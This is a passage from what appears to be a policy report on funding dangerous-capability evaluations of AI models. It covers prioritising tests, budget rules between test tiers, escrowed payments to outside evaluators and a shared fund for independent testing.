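Five full tests still leave six flagged versions unexamined, and about two of those are likely to be dangerous. The developer should keep the cut-off where it is, because raising it until the cheap test flags only five versions would hide the shortage without reducing the danger. It should apply safeguards to the six as if they had scored high on the full test, and use the list of them to argue for a bigger budget.

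It can also choose carefully which five to test. If the 11 flagged versions come from three base models, the strongest version of each should usually come first, because its result is evidence about the others. The remaining two tests could go to versions with special training in a dangerous skill. A version that already has every safeguard a high score would require can wait. The spare $300,000 could pay for a few mid-priced audits of versions that the cheap test cleared.

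Money also has to be divided between fields before it is divided between tiers. A dozen runs on a cyber range can cost about $2,000, while a biology laboratory trial can cost hundreds of thousands. If both fields drew on one budget and managers counted completed tests, they would choose cyber tests nearly every time. A separate allowance for biology prevents this, even if it pays for only one trial every two years or part of a trial shared with other developers.

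### Who may move money between tiers?

A budget that looks balanced in January can be very different by December, especially if a release is late and someone needs money quickly. The following rules are a proposal:

- The head of evaluations may move up to 10% of a tier's budget to another tier, as long as every required cheap test remains funded.
- Only the safety board may take more than that, or take any money from deep tests to pay for cheap ones.
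- The manager responsible for a release may ask for more testing but may not move money out of it.
- Unspent money stays in the evaluation budget for the following year.

The rules are stricter about moving money from expensive tests to cheaper ones because that is where the conflict of interest lies. Replacing one $500,000 test with 100 cheap ones would lengthen the list of completed evaluations but reduce the chance of finding a dangerous capability. Keeping unspent money in the evaluation budget matters for a similar reason. If the money returned to the product team, that team would profit whenever someone refused or delayed an expensive test.

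The developer should pay for outside evaluations in advance by putting the money in an account it can't withdraw from. The evaluator would decide how to use the money within an agreed scope and could finish the work even if the developer disliked the early results. The developer's security officer could still stop an unsafe run, but the money would stay with the evaluator.

A reserve of perhaps 10% to 20% of the budget would cover unexpected triggers. Without one, the team would have to abandon another test or wait for the next budget if an unusually strong model arrived late in the year.

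### When independent checks cost too much

Expensive tests can leave developers as the only people who can afford to check their own claims. Cole and colleagues spent about $48,800 running GPT-6 Astra on a single benchmark. At that price, a university group with Open Philanthropy's smallest grant of $200,000 could test four models and have less than $5,000 left for staff. If regulators demanded more attempts and longer runs, they would get better evidence from rich companies, but outsiders who could challenge that evidence might no longer be able to afford the tests.

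If an evaluator publishes its settings and the result of each attempt, others can look for mistakes without paying to repeat the runs. This works well for ordinary benchmarks, and Every Eval Ever already provides a format for it. It works less well for dangerous-capability evaluations because detailed logs may contain a usable attack. Others also can't tell from shared data what a better scaffold or a larger token budget would have achieved, so an independent evaluator must still be able to run new tests.

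Subsidised access deals with that problem more directly. A developer could offer free tokens to qualified evaluators, but it would then decide who qualified. It would be better if developers paid into a common fund and a body outside the companies distributed the money and credits. If ten developers each paid $3 million a year, the fund would receive $30 million annually, three times the American institute's current budget. Contributions could rise with revenue so that small developers paid less than the largest ones.

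Funding won't be enough if evaluators can't get access to the model, or can use only a heavily restricted version. Open Philanthropy expects tighter security requirements to make outside access harder. Rep. Josh Gottheimer, who introduced the American AI Security Act, argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. A common fund could help pay for clearances and secure workplaces, though a government would have to grant the clearances. The fund should also settle the terms of access before it pays for a test, including whether evaluators may use a low-refusal version or train the model further.
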